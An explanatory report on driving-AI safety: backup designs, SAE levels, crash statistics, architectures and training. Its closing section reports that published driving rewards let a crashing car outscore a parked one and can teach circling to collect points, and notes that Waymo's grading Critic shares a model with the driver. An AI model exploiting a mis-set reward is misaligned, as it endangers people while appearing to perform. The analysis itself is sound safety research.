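# An AI in Control of a Car: System-Level Safety With and Without Human Oversight

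## The designs being compared and the parts of the system

A driving AI is software that perceives the road, decides what to do and controls a car's steering, brakes and power. Carmakers sell it as an aid that a person in the driver's seat must watch, while robotaxi companies run it in cars with no driver. These arrangements differ mainly in their backup, the person or device that acts when the driving AI gets something wrong. The usual standard for judging them is the safety record of human drivers, whose crashes kill people every day.

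No large robotaxi service runs a driving AI without human backup. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven major operators of automated vehicles in the United States, all of which have remote staff who help when a vehicle cannot proceed or is unsure how to. In China, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes, Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide also use remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers and brakes the car directly. The practical question is therefore which backup to give the AI and how much it helps.

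### One stalled truck, five designs

Suppose a truck has broken down with its lights out in the right-hand lane of a divided highway, after midnight, in light rain. A car approaches from behind at 55 miles an hour, or about 80 feet a second, and the truck becomes visible at 300 feet. At that speed, the car would reach the truck in a little under four seconds. On the wet road, it can stop in time if it brakes within about a second of the truck becoming visible.

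When a human drives a car with AI safeguards, the driver has to see the truck and brake. If the driver does not react, automatic emergency braking applies the brakes. The software is the backup in this design, which is the reverse of the other four.

In supervised driving, the AI steers and sets the speed, while the person must keep watching and correct it at once. If the AI misses the truck, no alarm sounds. The person has to notice the truck, notice that the car is not slowing, and brake, all within that first second or so. Under European rules, this is the driver's job. In the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, systems of this kind "only assist the driver but never replace the driver".

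An AI that can request a takeover does all of the driving until it meets something it cannot handle. The person may look away but has to resume control on request. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines these roles, such a system should keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The truck is less than four seconds away, so the AI has to do the emergency braking itself. The request is useful only for trouble that appears earlier, such as a crash scene where police are already sending traffic to the exit.

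In driverless operation with remote assistance, nobody aboard has any duty to intervene. The AI brakes and the car stops behind the truck, which may be broken down or just waiting in a queue. The AI can ask a remote agent which it is, and the agent looks through the car's cameras and answers or suggests a way round. *Fleet response* (2024), by the American robotaxi company Waymo, likens this to phoning a friend, because the agent supplies context while the AI remains in control throughout. The agents play no part in the four seconds of braking. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that about 70 agents were on duty in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for about every 43 cars, which is far too few to watch each car's road continuously.

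An AI with no human to consult brakes in the same way, but it must then decide for itself whether to pass the truck in the next lane. If it cannot decide, the car stays stopped behind the truck in the dark until someone comes by.

On this highway, the AI can fail to detect the truck, or it can detect the truck but be unable to determine what to do next. Remote staff and takeover requests help only in the second case, because the AI has to detect its own difficulty before it requests help. If the AI misses the truck, the backup must already be monitoring the road. A supervising driver can do that, and so can an independent check, which is a separate technical system that can veto or replace the AI's commands.

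### Levels, operating conditions and the safe stop

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the driving is divided between the person and the system. A human driving with safeguards such as emergency braking is at Level 0, because these safeguards act only for a moment. Level 1 adds sustained help with either steering or speed. Supervised driving is Level 2, and a system that relies on a person to answer takeover requests is Level 3. At Level 4 the AI can also bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help, so this level covers driverless operation with or without remote assistance. Level 5 extends this ability to any road and any conditions that an ordinary driver could manage.

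SAE International rejects reading its levels as a ranking, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. The manufacturer assigns a car's level according to the roles it intends, and no test can establish it. A person who has dozed off in a Level 3 car still counts as the one who will take over. The level therefore identifies who has the duty to act, but not how often they act in time. A robotaxi that sometimes needs a remote person to take over the driving after a failure is Level 3, even if nobody is in the car. If the remote staff only advise, it can be Level 4.

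Every system below Level 5 also has operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which its maker designed it. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, though their task is far easier than that of a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather. A crash rate therefore means little unless the operating conditions are known. The fair comparison is with the human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads.

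Level 3 and Level 4 systems must detect the limits of their operating conditions and not drive beyond them. The SAE definitions do not require this of supervised systems, so the person must judge whether the road suits the system as well as whether the system is driving properly.

A safe stop is the state a car brings itself to when it cannot or should not continue. It can mean pulling onto the shoulder, returning to a depot, or halting in the lane. These are not equally safe, since a car that halts in its lane at night becomes an obstacle for the next driver, like the stalled truck in the example. Some failures leave the AI no choice of where to stop. If the main power fails and then the backup power fails too, the AI stops running and a basic vehicle function brakes the car to a halt wherever it is. SAE International does not count that as a safe stop.

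The SAE definitions make the person responsible for bringing a Level 3 car to a safe stop. Regulators have since required the car to stop itself safely if nobody takes over. According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 imposes this requirement on new vehicle types from July 2027. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security products, describes a similar requirement in the new United Nations rules.

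### The safety case

A UN vehicle standards forum adopted those rules in June 2026. They require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must submit a safety case rather than meet a single pass mark. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting once the cars are in service. Adoption by the forum does not make the rules law everywhere, because each signatory goes through its own national process and may decide that it cannot adopt the text, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment*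 (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

A safety case argues that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not that it is zero. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) gives Waymo's target as the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase that the industry and its regulators both use. What counts as unreasonable is still unsettled. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) lists twelve criteria for deciding that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the argument. An obvious weakness is that the company with most to gain from a launch writes the case for it, so much depends on how rigorously outsiders examine the evidence. The UN rules do at least require audits of the manufacturer's safety management and a recorder in each vehicle that preserves the relevant data.

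### What the system level adds

Several of the failures already on record would not show up in a test of the AI's driving alone, such as putting it on the highway many times and counting how often it avoids the truck. That count still matters a great deal.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all the companies it questioned assured it that their driving AI would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. But it also describes a case in which National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. This happened even though the AI and the helper were each supposed to catch the other's mistakes.

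In Austin, Texas, in early 2026, a Waymo car failed to respond correctly and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a local police officer, rather than a remote agent, drove the car out of the way. The stationary car had endangered people who were nowhere near it. The officer needed a steering wheel to move it, but ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that by July American regulators were clearing some robotaxis to run without one.

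Joint failures can also begin inside the car. SAE International points out that a driving AI may share a processor or some code with the car's other systems. If an emergency brake runs on the same processor, one fault can disable both the AI and its safeguard. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards, or many cars, at the same time. A fleet is exposed to it because thousands of cars run the same software, so a mistake in one update affects all of them.

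The company behind the fleet decides how many remote staff to employ, how to train them and when to send the cars into harder conditions. Developers already look beyond driving skill. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) divides hazards into three categories, and only one of them is behaviour on the road. Outsiders have trouble checking the rest. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their remote staff step in.

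### A formula for the risk

The parts fit together in one expression:

Risk per mile = the sum, over all hazards, of (how often the hazard occurs) × (chance that the AI fails in it) × (chance that the backup also fails, given that the AI failed) × (chance of severe harm)

For a human driving with safeguards, the human's failures go in the second factor and the emergency brake's in the third.

This example uses invented round numbers to calculate the risk from a stalled truck under supervised driving. Over 100 million miles, cars encounter 10,000 stalled vehicles in their lane, or one every 10,000 miles. The AI fails in 10 of those encounters, or one in 1,000. The supervising driver also fails in 5 of those 10, and one in five of the resulting collisions causes severe harm. Multiplying 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/5 gives one severe crash per 100 million miles from this hazard.

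The "one in two" is the hardest figure to get right, because it must measure how often drivers miss the vehicles on which the AI fails. Suppose the company had instead tested its supervising drivers on every sort of stalled vehicle. Of the 10,000 vehicles, say 9,900 are easy to see, with hazard lights flashing, and 100 are dark trucks in the rain. The drivers miss 50 of each kind, or 1 in 100 overall. With that figure in the third place, the formula gives one severe crash in 5 billion miles. That rate is fifty times too low, because the AI's 10 failures are all among the dark trucks, and the drivers miss half of those.

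The two failures can be linked in ways other than shared difficulty. A person who has seen the AI brake correctly every evening for a year may have stopped looking. A remote helper sees the road through the same wet camera as the AI. And when the AI doesn't detect the truck at all, it sends no request, so the third factor is 1 for remote assistance, however skilled the staff are.

The factor therefore has to be estimated from actual AI failures, which become rarer as the AI improves, making the backup harder to measure. In the invented example, there are 10 failures in 100 million miles, too few to tell a backup that catches half of them from one that catches three-quarters.

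The formula also gives an average, which doesn't show how harm is spread. A software fault that stops a whole fleet on one afternoon can add no more to the yearly rate than the same number of cars breaking down separately, though the effects on a city would be very different.

Backups also add hazards. An emergency brake that fires at a shadow can cause a rear-end collision, and a safe stop in a traffic lane at night leaves a stationary vehicle on the road. Any estimate of a backup's benefit has to subtract the harm it causes from the harm it prevents.

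## Human error and the road deaths an AI driver could prevent

Crashes on American roads killed an estimated 36,640 people in 2025, about 100 a day, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, the second-lowest rate on record, after 2014's. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, press release, November 2026).

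These rates are hard to beat. At the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers cover about 91 million miles for each death, which would take someone who drives 12,000 miles a year more than 7,000 years. The benchmark also varies by year and by state. In 2021 the rate was 1.38, so an AI that only matched the average driver of that year would be about 25% deadlier than the average driver of 2025. State rates range from an estimated 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico.

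Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). The 21% is the fall in the death rate per head of population since 2011. The number of deaths fell by 9%, according to iRAP's *WHO new data*. The Global Burden of Disease study put the toll higher, at 1.34 million for 2023, as The Star (2026) reported. More than half of the dead were not in a car, and nearly a third were motorcyclists. Low- and middle-income countries account for 92% of the deaths, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). An AI that drives cars can prevent collisions between cars and motorcycles, but not crashes in which a motorcyclist skids off the road alone.

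### What drivers were doing when people died

Traffic crashes killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024, the latest year with a full breakdown of deaths, according to official counts in NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026).

| Factor in the crash | Deaths in 2024, official count | Share of all deaths | Estimate by other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol-impaired driver | 11,904 | 30% | |
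| Speeding | 11,288 | 29% | |
| Distraction | 3,208 | 8.2% | 10,546 (in 2019) |
| Drowsiness | 644 | 1.6% | 6,326 (in 2023) |

One crash can belong in several rows, so adding the rows together would count some deaths more than once. The factor named in a row also did not necessarily cause the crash. For example, the alcohol row includes a death if any driver or rider in the crash had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more, whoever was at fault.

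The official counts for distraction and drowsiness are probably far too low. No test can show that a driver was looking at a phone the way a blood test can show alcohol. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) notes that some police forms have no box for distraction. It also cites a federal study, based on observations of everyday driving, that put the share of all crashes involving distraction at 29%. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2024) used a statistical model to infer which drivers in fatal crashes had been drowsy, and estimated that 17.6% of fatal crashes between 2017 and 2021 involved a drowsy driver. *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (2026), from GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, applies the same research to 2023 and estimates about ten times the official number of drowsy-driving deaths.

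A driving AI doesn't drink, text or fall asleep, but whether that saves lives depends on the car's design. A driverless car can carry a drunk person without any help from them, while a supervised system still needs someone sober and awake in the driver's seat. According to NHTSA, 61% of the people who died in alcohol-impaired crashes in 2024 were the impaired drivers themselves, so much of the benefit depends on whether people who have been drinking choose the driverless car. About one in seven of the impaired drivers in fatal crashes was riding a motorcycle, and a robotaxi could replace those trips only if the riders left their motorcycles at home.

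Drunk driving also complicates the human benchmark. Without the deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes, the 2024 rate drops from 1.19 to about 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles. The true rate for sober driving is a little higher, because the calculation should also exclude the miles driven drunk. An AI with a rate of 1.0 would therefore have been safer than the average driver that year but more dangerous than a sober one. GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) objects that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless while it tolerates more than 36,000 deaths a year from human driving. The average driver is the right benchmark for whether replacing all human drivers would save lives, but it is too lenient for a passenger who would otherwise drive home sober.

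Bad behaviour is also less common in fatal crashes than the table might suggest. NHTSA found that 57% of the 41,912 drivers of cars and light trucks in fatal crashes in 2024 were not drunk, not speeding and wearing a seat belt. Some did nothing wrong and were hit by someone else. Others made ordinary mistakes, such as misjudging a gap, and an AI has to make fewer of those mistakes too.

### Where the 94% comes from

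Advocates of driverless cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. The number comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), a two-page NHTSA brief by Santokh Singh. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, which Singh weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. For each crash, they normally recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash and often the last in a chain of failures. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, and could not determine it in the remaining 2%.

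The brief warns that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Suppose a human driver notices the stalled truck in the rain a second too late and hits it. The truck had broken down, its lights were out, the road was wet and dark, and the driver was slow to look. Only the driver's slowness is the critical reason, so the crash is counted in the 94%, even though working lights on the truck might have prevented it just as well.

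The coding leaves things out even in cases assigned to drivers. NHTSA reports from the same survey that sleepiness was the critical reason in 3.2% of these cases, yet investigators judged 7% of drivers to be fatigued. The investigators also did not inspect the vehicles in detail and inferred mechanical faults mainly from what they could see outside, so they could easily have missed a fault inside the brakes.

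The sample also leaves out some crashes. Mueller (2021), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, reports that the survey included a crash only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, someone called an ambulance, and at least one vehicle needed towing. The survey would have excluded the stalled truck crash, which happened after midnight.

Even if the 94% measured cause perfectly, it would not show that an AI would prevent 94% of crashes, because a survey of crashes includes only the drivers' failures. In 2024, Americans drove about 533,000 miles for each crash that police recorded, and no one recorded the times they braked for children, dogs and other people's mistakes. Replacing the driver removes that skill along with the errors. As an invented example, suppose drivers cause 94 of 100 crashes. If an AI avoids all 94 but has 40 new crashes that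 a person would have avoided, 46 remain, a reduction of 54%. Estimating the real reduction therefore requires knowing how many new crashes an AI would have, which the 94% does not measure.

### A third of crashes, or nearly three-quarters

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, tried to work out which errors an AI would actually remove. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, went back to the case files of the same survey. Instead of a single critical reason, they recorded all the driver-related factors that contributed to each crash, in five categories:

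- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction or noticing a hazard too late
- predicting, such as misjudging a gap or another vehicle's speed
- planning and deciding, such as driving too fast or following too closely
- execution, such as overcorrecting in a skid
- incapacitation, from alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep

They then imagined that every vehicle on the road drove itself, perceived better than a person and could not be incapacitated, but otherwise drove as people do. They counted a crash as prevented if it involved incapacitation (10% of crashes) or if perception was the only thing that went wrong (23%). In total, 33% of crashes would be prevented, and the other 67% could still happen.

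Because of the word "only", a crash stays in the 67% if the driver was speeding and also saw the pedestrian late, although an AI that saw the pedestrian two seconds sooner might have stopped even from the higher speed. The estimate is too pessimistic in this respect. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) acknowledges that the estimate also requires sensors that work perfectly and systems that never malfunction, which makes it optimistic in another respect.

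Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of AV companies and advocacy groups, objected on the day the IIHS study came out. PAVE (2020) argued that an AI also chooses its speed and can be programmed never to speed or break the law. The study had found speeding in 23% of crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15%. Adding this 38% to the 34% in the version then in circulation gives 72%. PAVE also said that no developer had hinted at letting riders trade safety for speed (Automotive Fleet, *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020).

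The two sides are closer than the headlines suggested. Jessica Cicchino, a co-author of the study, told reporters that the share prevented depends on how companies program the cars, and that cars that obey every speed limit would prevent more, according to Transport Topics' *Study*. Her team's estimate of a third was for cars that take the same risks as people, which nobody in the industry proposed to build.

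PAVE's 72% still oversimplifies, because it assumes that no crash involved both speeding and an illegal manoeuvre, and that removing either one would always have prevented the crash. Many crashes had several factors. Planning, execution and prediction errors appear in 41%, 23% and 17% of crashes, which adds up to more than the 67% that remain. Obeying the law also takes more than keeping to a speed limit, which is easy to program. A car has to judge the right speed for a wet road beside a playground, and it has to recognise a situation before it can apply the rule for it. The Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus did so because it acted on a remote helper's mistake.

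Road data now offer a better guide than either calculation. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. That is much closer to the predicted 72% than to the predicted third, at least for one company on city streets. The comparison is indirect because both predictions were about roads without human drivers, and human drivers still hit Waymo's cars.

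None of these percentages converts directly into lives saved. PAVE described the 2020 study as a finding about road deaths, but the study counted crashes, and only about one police-reported crash in 170 is fatal. Incapacitation of every kind featured in 10% of the crashes studied, while crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers account for 30% of deaths. By avoiding drunk and drowsy driving, an AI may therefore be able to prevent a larger share of deaths than of crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the source of the 68% figure, found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but that distance is too short to settle the question, since human drivers would have had only about half a death over it at the national rate.

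### Where the errors go when nobody drives

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), Missy Cummings, an engineer who specialises in how people and automation work together, drew five lessons from her time as senior safety adviser at NHTSA. The first is that automation moves human error in driving rather than removing it, from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, where programmers make it. An error in the code can go unnoticed for months until particular circumstances trigger it, which makes it harder to deal with than a driver's lapse.

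Her clearest case is a crash in March 2023, when a car from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus. The car's lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, had detected the bus correctly. But the software used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to predict where the rear would be, and rejected the lidar data. The people who built the model had not prepared it for a bus that bends in the middle, so the crash came from their error rather than from a distracted driver.

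This case also supports her lesson about upkeep. A model trained on one city's buses can get worse when the fleet moves to a city with different buses, a problem engineers call model drift. New scooters and construction zones have the same effect, so developers have to keep retraining the model. They also have to keep updating maps, which become wrong as soon as a road crew moves the lanes.

In June 2022 another Cruise car began a left turn, predicted that an oncoming car would turn too, and stopped in the middle of the intersection. The oncoming car was going too fast to turn, and it hit the Cruise car, injuring people in both vehicles. Cummings uses the crash to argue that these systems make statistical guesses and lack judgment when they are uncertain. The crash also fits the warning from Mueller and colleagues, because the Cruise car detected the oncoming car but made errors in prediction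 and planning.

Cummings's other two lessons concern failures that are hard to foresee, such as cars braking hard for no visible reason, and effects on the wider traffic system. About 20 Cruise cars once caused a large traffic jam when they lost their connection to the remote-operations centre, and a Waymo car blocked a San Francisco street because someone had not fully closed its back door. Management is largely responsible for such failures, and she expects companies to cut corners on testing unless regulators stop them.

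She wrote that self-driving cars seemed to suffer about twice as many rear-end collisions as cars driven by people, and linked this to unexpected braking. But Teoh and colleagues later found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones. Reporting rules may explain some of the difference between the two findings. Until 2025, companies had to report even tiny bumps, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues judged only 22% of the 736 company-reported crashes they studied serious enough that a human driver would have reported them to the police. Their rear-end result covers only Waymo. Her claim remains untested for the other companies, which do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

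The main argument, that error moves from the driver to the system, seems right. But it leaves open whether the new errors do more or less harm than the old ones. The crash rate helps answer this because it includes crashes of every cause. If bad code or stale training data makes a Waymo car hit another vehicle, that crash counts against Waymo like any other, so the 68% reduction already accounts for such errors.

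### Correcting an error once

Human drivers cannot pass on what they learn from a crash. Someone who rear-ends a bus at 19 may be careful around buses for life, but next year's new drivers will not have learned that lesson. In 2024, drivers aged 15 to 20 were in 4,703 fatal crashes, about 13% of the total. Templeton points out in *IIHS is wrong* (2020) that society accepts the danger from inexperienced teenagers because driving is how they become safer adults. A company that fixes how its software handles articulated buses can apply the fix to every car it runs, including those it builds later.

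Societies can make human error less deadly. The American road death rate fell from 3.35 per 100 million miles in 1975 to 1.19 in 2024, with people still driving. Seat belts, airbags and better roads let more people survive drivers' mistakes, and they would also save lives in driverless cars.

The drawback of shared software is that every car has the same error until the company corrects it. Suppose a fault causes one crash per million miles in a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week, or three crashes a week. If the company needs three crashes to spot the pattern and two more weeks to write, test and release a correction, the fault causes nine crashes before it is corrected. With 300,000 cars, the third crash comes within two hours. But the correction still takes two weeks, and the fault causes another 600 crashes in that time unless the company takes the cars off the road.

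## How a driving AI turns sensor data into decisions, and where it errs

A driving AI's design affects where its errors begin and whether engineers can find them. Older designs divide driving into separate stages, while some newer ones use a single network trained to do everything. An unprotected left turn, in which a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow, illustrates the difference. In 2022, a Cruise car making such a turn stopped in front of an oncoming vehicle.

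### A left turn in five stages

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides the older, modular design into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left, and an oncoming car is 300 feet away.

Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures distance, and radar measures speed. Perception turns these signals into a list of objects, such as an oncoming car 300 feet away at 30 miles an hour and a pedestrian on the far kerb. Prediction estimates what each will do next, perhaps a 95% chance that the oncoming car goes straight and a 5% chance that it turns. Planning then compares possible paths. The oncoming car will arrive in just under seven seconds and the AI's own turn takes four and a half, so going now leaves about two seconds to spare. Control converts the chosen path into steering and acceleration. The cycle repeats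 several times a second, so the AI can change its plan.

Now suppose perception got the speed wrong, and the oncoming car is actually doing 45 miles an hour. It will arrive in about four and a half seconds, just as the turning car is leaving its lane. Prediction and planning work as designed, but they use the wrong speed. Kapse calls this error propagation. A later cycle may correct the speed, but by then the turning car may already be in the oncoming car's way.

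Modules can also lose information that perception had. According to Kapse, they typically pass on only a box around each object and a label. If an oncoming driver flashes the headlights to let the car go first, the planner doesn't receive that signal unless an engineer has provided for it.

### The same turn in a single network

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that maps sensor data to a driving path or control commands. For the left turn, it takes camera images and the route as input and outputs a path for the next few seconds. It doesn't have to output a list of cars or an explicit speed for the oncoming car. It has learned from recordings of human drivers, so any visual cue that helped it reproduce their driving, including flashed headlights, can affect the path.

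End-to-end driving is an old idea. Kapse describes ALVINN, a 1989 network that steered a vehicle along a road using a laser range finder and a camera image of only 30 by 32 points. Tesla adopted an end-to-end design much more recently. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug" but that "codifying human values was really difficult", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. One of his examples, reported by Teslarati, is judging whether animals on the road intend to cross or stay put.

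The modular design's greatest strength is that it is easier to debug. If the modular car turns in front of the oncoming one, an engineer can find the mistaken estimate of 30 miles an hour in the log and correct the speed estimation. Engineers can also test speed estimation separately, using thousands of cars whose true speeds they know. An end-to-end model may have no explicit speed estimate to check. Agarwal (2026), General Motors' director of onboard autonomy, argues in *Compound AI*, his account of the company's design, that pure end-to-end systems are hard to test and debug because they lack boundaries between components. He also thinks they need much more data than modular systems but cope better with new places and situations.

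Neither the modular nor the end-to-end design is clearly better at containing errors. In a modular system, one module can pass on a wrong speed, which the next module uses as if it were correct. An end-to-end model has no such handover, but its errors can arise anywhere in the network. Retraining it to fix one left turn may also change how it drives at other junctions, so engineers have to test the whole drive again.

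### What the companies use now

Several leading companies now combine the two designs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes replacing many specialised modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, with fewer, larger models. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts exchange learned numerical representations, and training adjusts all the parts together, as in an end-to-end model. The system also produces a readable description of objects and roads that a separate validation layer can use to check the proposed path. A vision-language model, which combines images with general knowledge, helps with unusual scenes.

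Agarwal describes much the same combination at General Motors. Mobileye uses separate models for sensing, planning and acting, and adds safety rules written by hand rather than learned (*Compound AI*, 2025). Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further towards a single network, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. Waymo has more than 200 million driverless miles, so its claim is worth taking seriously, but it published no test results with it. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its head start. The objection that end-to-end systems are black boxes is also weaker than it used to be, since Teslarati reports that Tesla has built tools to make its network interpretable.

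### Imitation, and why small errors grow

Much of this software first learns by imitation. Developers train a model to do what a human driver did in each recorded situation. But nearly all the recordings start from positions that a competent human reached. If the model turns slightly too wide, it enters a position that its training data barely cover, so its next decision is more likely to be wrong too.

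*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a model trained to imitate a human errs with probability e per step in situations the human encountered, its expected extra loss over T steps can grow as fast as e × T².

For example, suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000. A ten-second turn has 100 steps, so an error begins in about one turn in 100. If the model recovers at once, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.0001 × 100, or 0.01 per turn. In the worst case it never recovers, and every later step is wrong too. The first error comes on average about halfway through, so about 50 steps are wrong, and the expected number rises to about 0.5 per turn. The bound, e × T², is 1. If the turn takes 20 seconds, an error is twice as likely and leads to twice as many wrong steps, so the expected number is four times as high.

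Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Developers first train the model on the expert's drives. They then let the model drive, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each one. They add these answers to the training data, retrain the model and repeat. The model thus learns to recover from its own mistakes, such as turning too wide.

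This can bring the expected number of wrong steps down to about e × T × u, where u is the most wrong steps that one mistake can lead to if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can always recover within five steps, the ten-second turn has at most 0.0001 × 100 × 5, or 0.05, wrong steps on average. However, the error rate now has to be low in the situations the model itself gets into, which are often harder than the human's. Some mistakes are also impossible to recover from. If the car has already pulled out in front of a truck, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

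Recent models still have this problem. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six published driving models on 269 turns in three simulators built from recordings of real roads. In a common test where models plan four seconds of driving from a recorded moment, four of the models planned between 86% and 95% of turns successfully. When all six models drove through the turns themselves, they completed only 36% on average. The recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%, depending on the simulator.

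Most failures had nothing to do with traffic. The cars usually left the road or hit something beside it, and the AI was at fault for a collision with another vehicle in only about a tenth of failures. Inside junctions, one model's plan strayed more than a metre from the human's path in 2% to 3% of moments when the model started from the human's position, but in 12% when it continued from its own position. Rotating the car by four degrees at the junction entrance made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, while moving it five centimetres sideways made almost no difference.

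Gao and colleagues then retrained part of an open-source lane-keeping model. Training on driving logs raised its pass rate in one simulator from 19% to 51%, and DAgger, which trains a model on its own drives, raised it to 76%. The model also improved in the other two simulators, where it had not trained, but it still failed about half of the turns there. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), another team reports that training a model on its own drives cut the share of moments within a tenth of a second of a collision by 45%.

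These results show that a good score on recorded moments is poor evidence that a model can drive. The models tested were research models, so the failure rate of two turns in three may not apply to Waymo's or Tesla's cars.

### How a reward can be wrong

Developers can also train a model with reinforcement learning. The model drives in a simulator, gaining points for outcomes such as progress and losing them for ones such as collisions. Training makes actions that lead to more points more likely. This lets the model learn manoeuvres that no human demonstrated, but it will also exploit any mistake in how points are assigned.

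Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked the reward functions in published research. For nine papers, they could calculate the scores of two simple trips. In one, the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the trip with the crash higher.

They then calculated how often a car could crash under each reward and still score as well as a parked car. Suppose a reward gives one point per mile and takes away 50 for a crash. A car that crashes once every 50 miles scores the same as a parked one, and a car that crashes once every 60 miles scores higher. The penalty would have to be 533,000 points for driving to outscore parking only when the car crashes less often than the 2024 American average of one police-recorded crash per 533,000 miles.

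Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still be acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimated the teenager's crash rate only roughly. One of the nine rewards came from work on a racing video game, which they say should not be judged by real-world standards.

*A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) has the same problem. Its reward gives 1.5 points for each unit of distance along the lane and subtracts 5 for a collision. If the unit is a metre, a collision cancels the reward for three and a third metres of progress. At that rate, a car that drives 100 metres and then crashes earns at least 145 points, while a parked car earns none.

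Small crash penalties are practical early in training, when a model crashes constantly and a huge penalty may teach it not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

A reward can also go wrong by prescribing how to drive instead of measuring the result. Knox and colleagues found this flaw in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. One example is a penalty for changing lanes, which also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. A carelessly designed reward for progress can teach a car to drive in circles and collect the same points repeatedly.

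The rewards they examined came from research papers, and the companies' own may be much better. Waymo and General Motors both describe training with rewards, but neither account gives the weights, so outsiders cannot repeat this calculation for their cars. At Waymo, a separate AI called the Critic grades the driving, partly so that the driving AI does not grade itself. But the driving AI, the Critic and the simulator all derive from one large model, so they could share the same errors. If that model misinterprets an object, the driving AI might make a mistake that the Critic misses.

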